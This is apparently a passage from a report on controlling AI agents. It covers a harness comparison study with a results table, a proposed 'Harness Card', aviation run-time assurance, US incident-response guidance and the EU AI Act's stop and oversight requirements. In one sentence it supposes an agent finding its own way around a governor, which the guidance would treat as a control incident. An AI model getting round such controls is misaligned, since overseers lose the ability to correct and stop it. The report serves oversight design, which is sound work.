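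One study tested three models of similar ability, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on 100 programming tasks with three harnesses. The simplest had no retries or checks. The second had shorter context, briefer tool descriptions and organised retries. The fullest added checks at every step, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier state.

| Model | Simplest harness | Improved harness | Fullest harness |
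|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved the score by only 2.5 to 5. A different model scored highest under each harness, but these rankings are weak evidence, because each score comes from only two runs of 100 tasks and some gaps are as small as half a point. Zhang and colleagues also chose models that were close on a public leaderboard, so their scores were bound to be close. The gains from the fullest harness are more convincing, but it differed from the simplest one in many ways, so the experiment cannot show which check helped.

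Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score come with a "Harness Card" covering execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Governance includes permissions and the points where a person must approve an action. For a governor, the card should also give the measured variable, thresholds, gain, delay, authority, fallback action and version. Zhang and colleagues also recommend testing at least two models with at least two harnesses. A company could use the same design to test two models with and without its governor, which would show whether the governor's benefit is likely to persist when the model changes.

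### Standards and law

Aviation already has a standard for limiting software that engineers cannot fully verify in advance. ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving such software safe at the design stage. As in the Simplex architecture, a safety monitor disconnects the complex software and starts a recovery function if the software is failing or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state. The standard therefore requires a recovery function as well as a way to disconnect the software. Its examples include a machine-learning autopilot and a requirement on timing and delay.

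Standards for AI agents are less developed. The US standards agency NIST began an initiative on them in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's aims as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

More specific advice followed in October, when NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It gives ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Shutting down unwanted activity is only part of one practice. Others are to validate and secure the monitors, keep and analyse evidence, strengthen containment before the agent resumes work, and notify the government. The guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. An agent that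 found its own way around a governor could meet that definition, so the company should keep records of how it happened before changing the threshold.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets binding requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Cutting an agent's access halfway through moving a database would not be enough. The overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, detect anomalies and override its output. Other articles require automatic logs and resilience to errors and faults.

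The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which addresses the kind of late change that Boeing made to MCAS. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A documented limit on how far retraining may change an agent could therefore help determine whether each new version needs another assessment.
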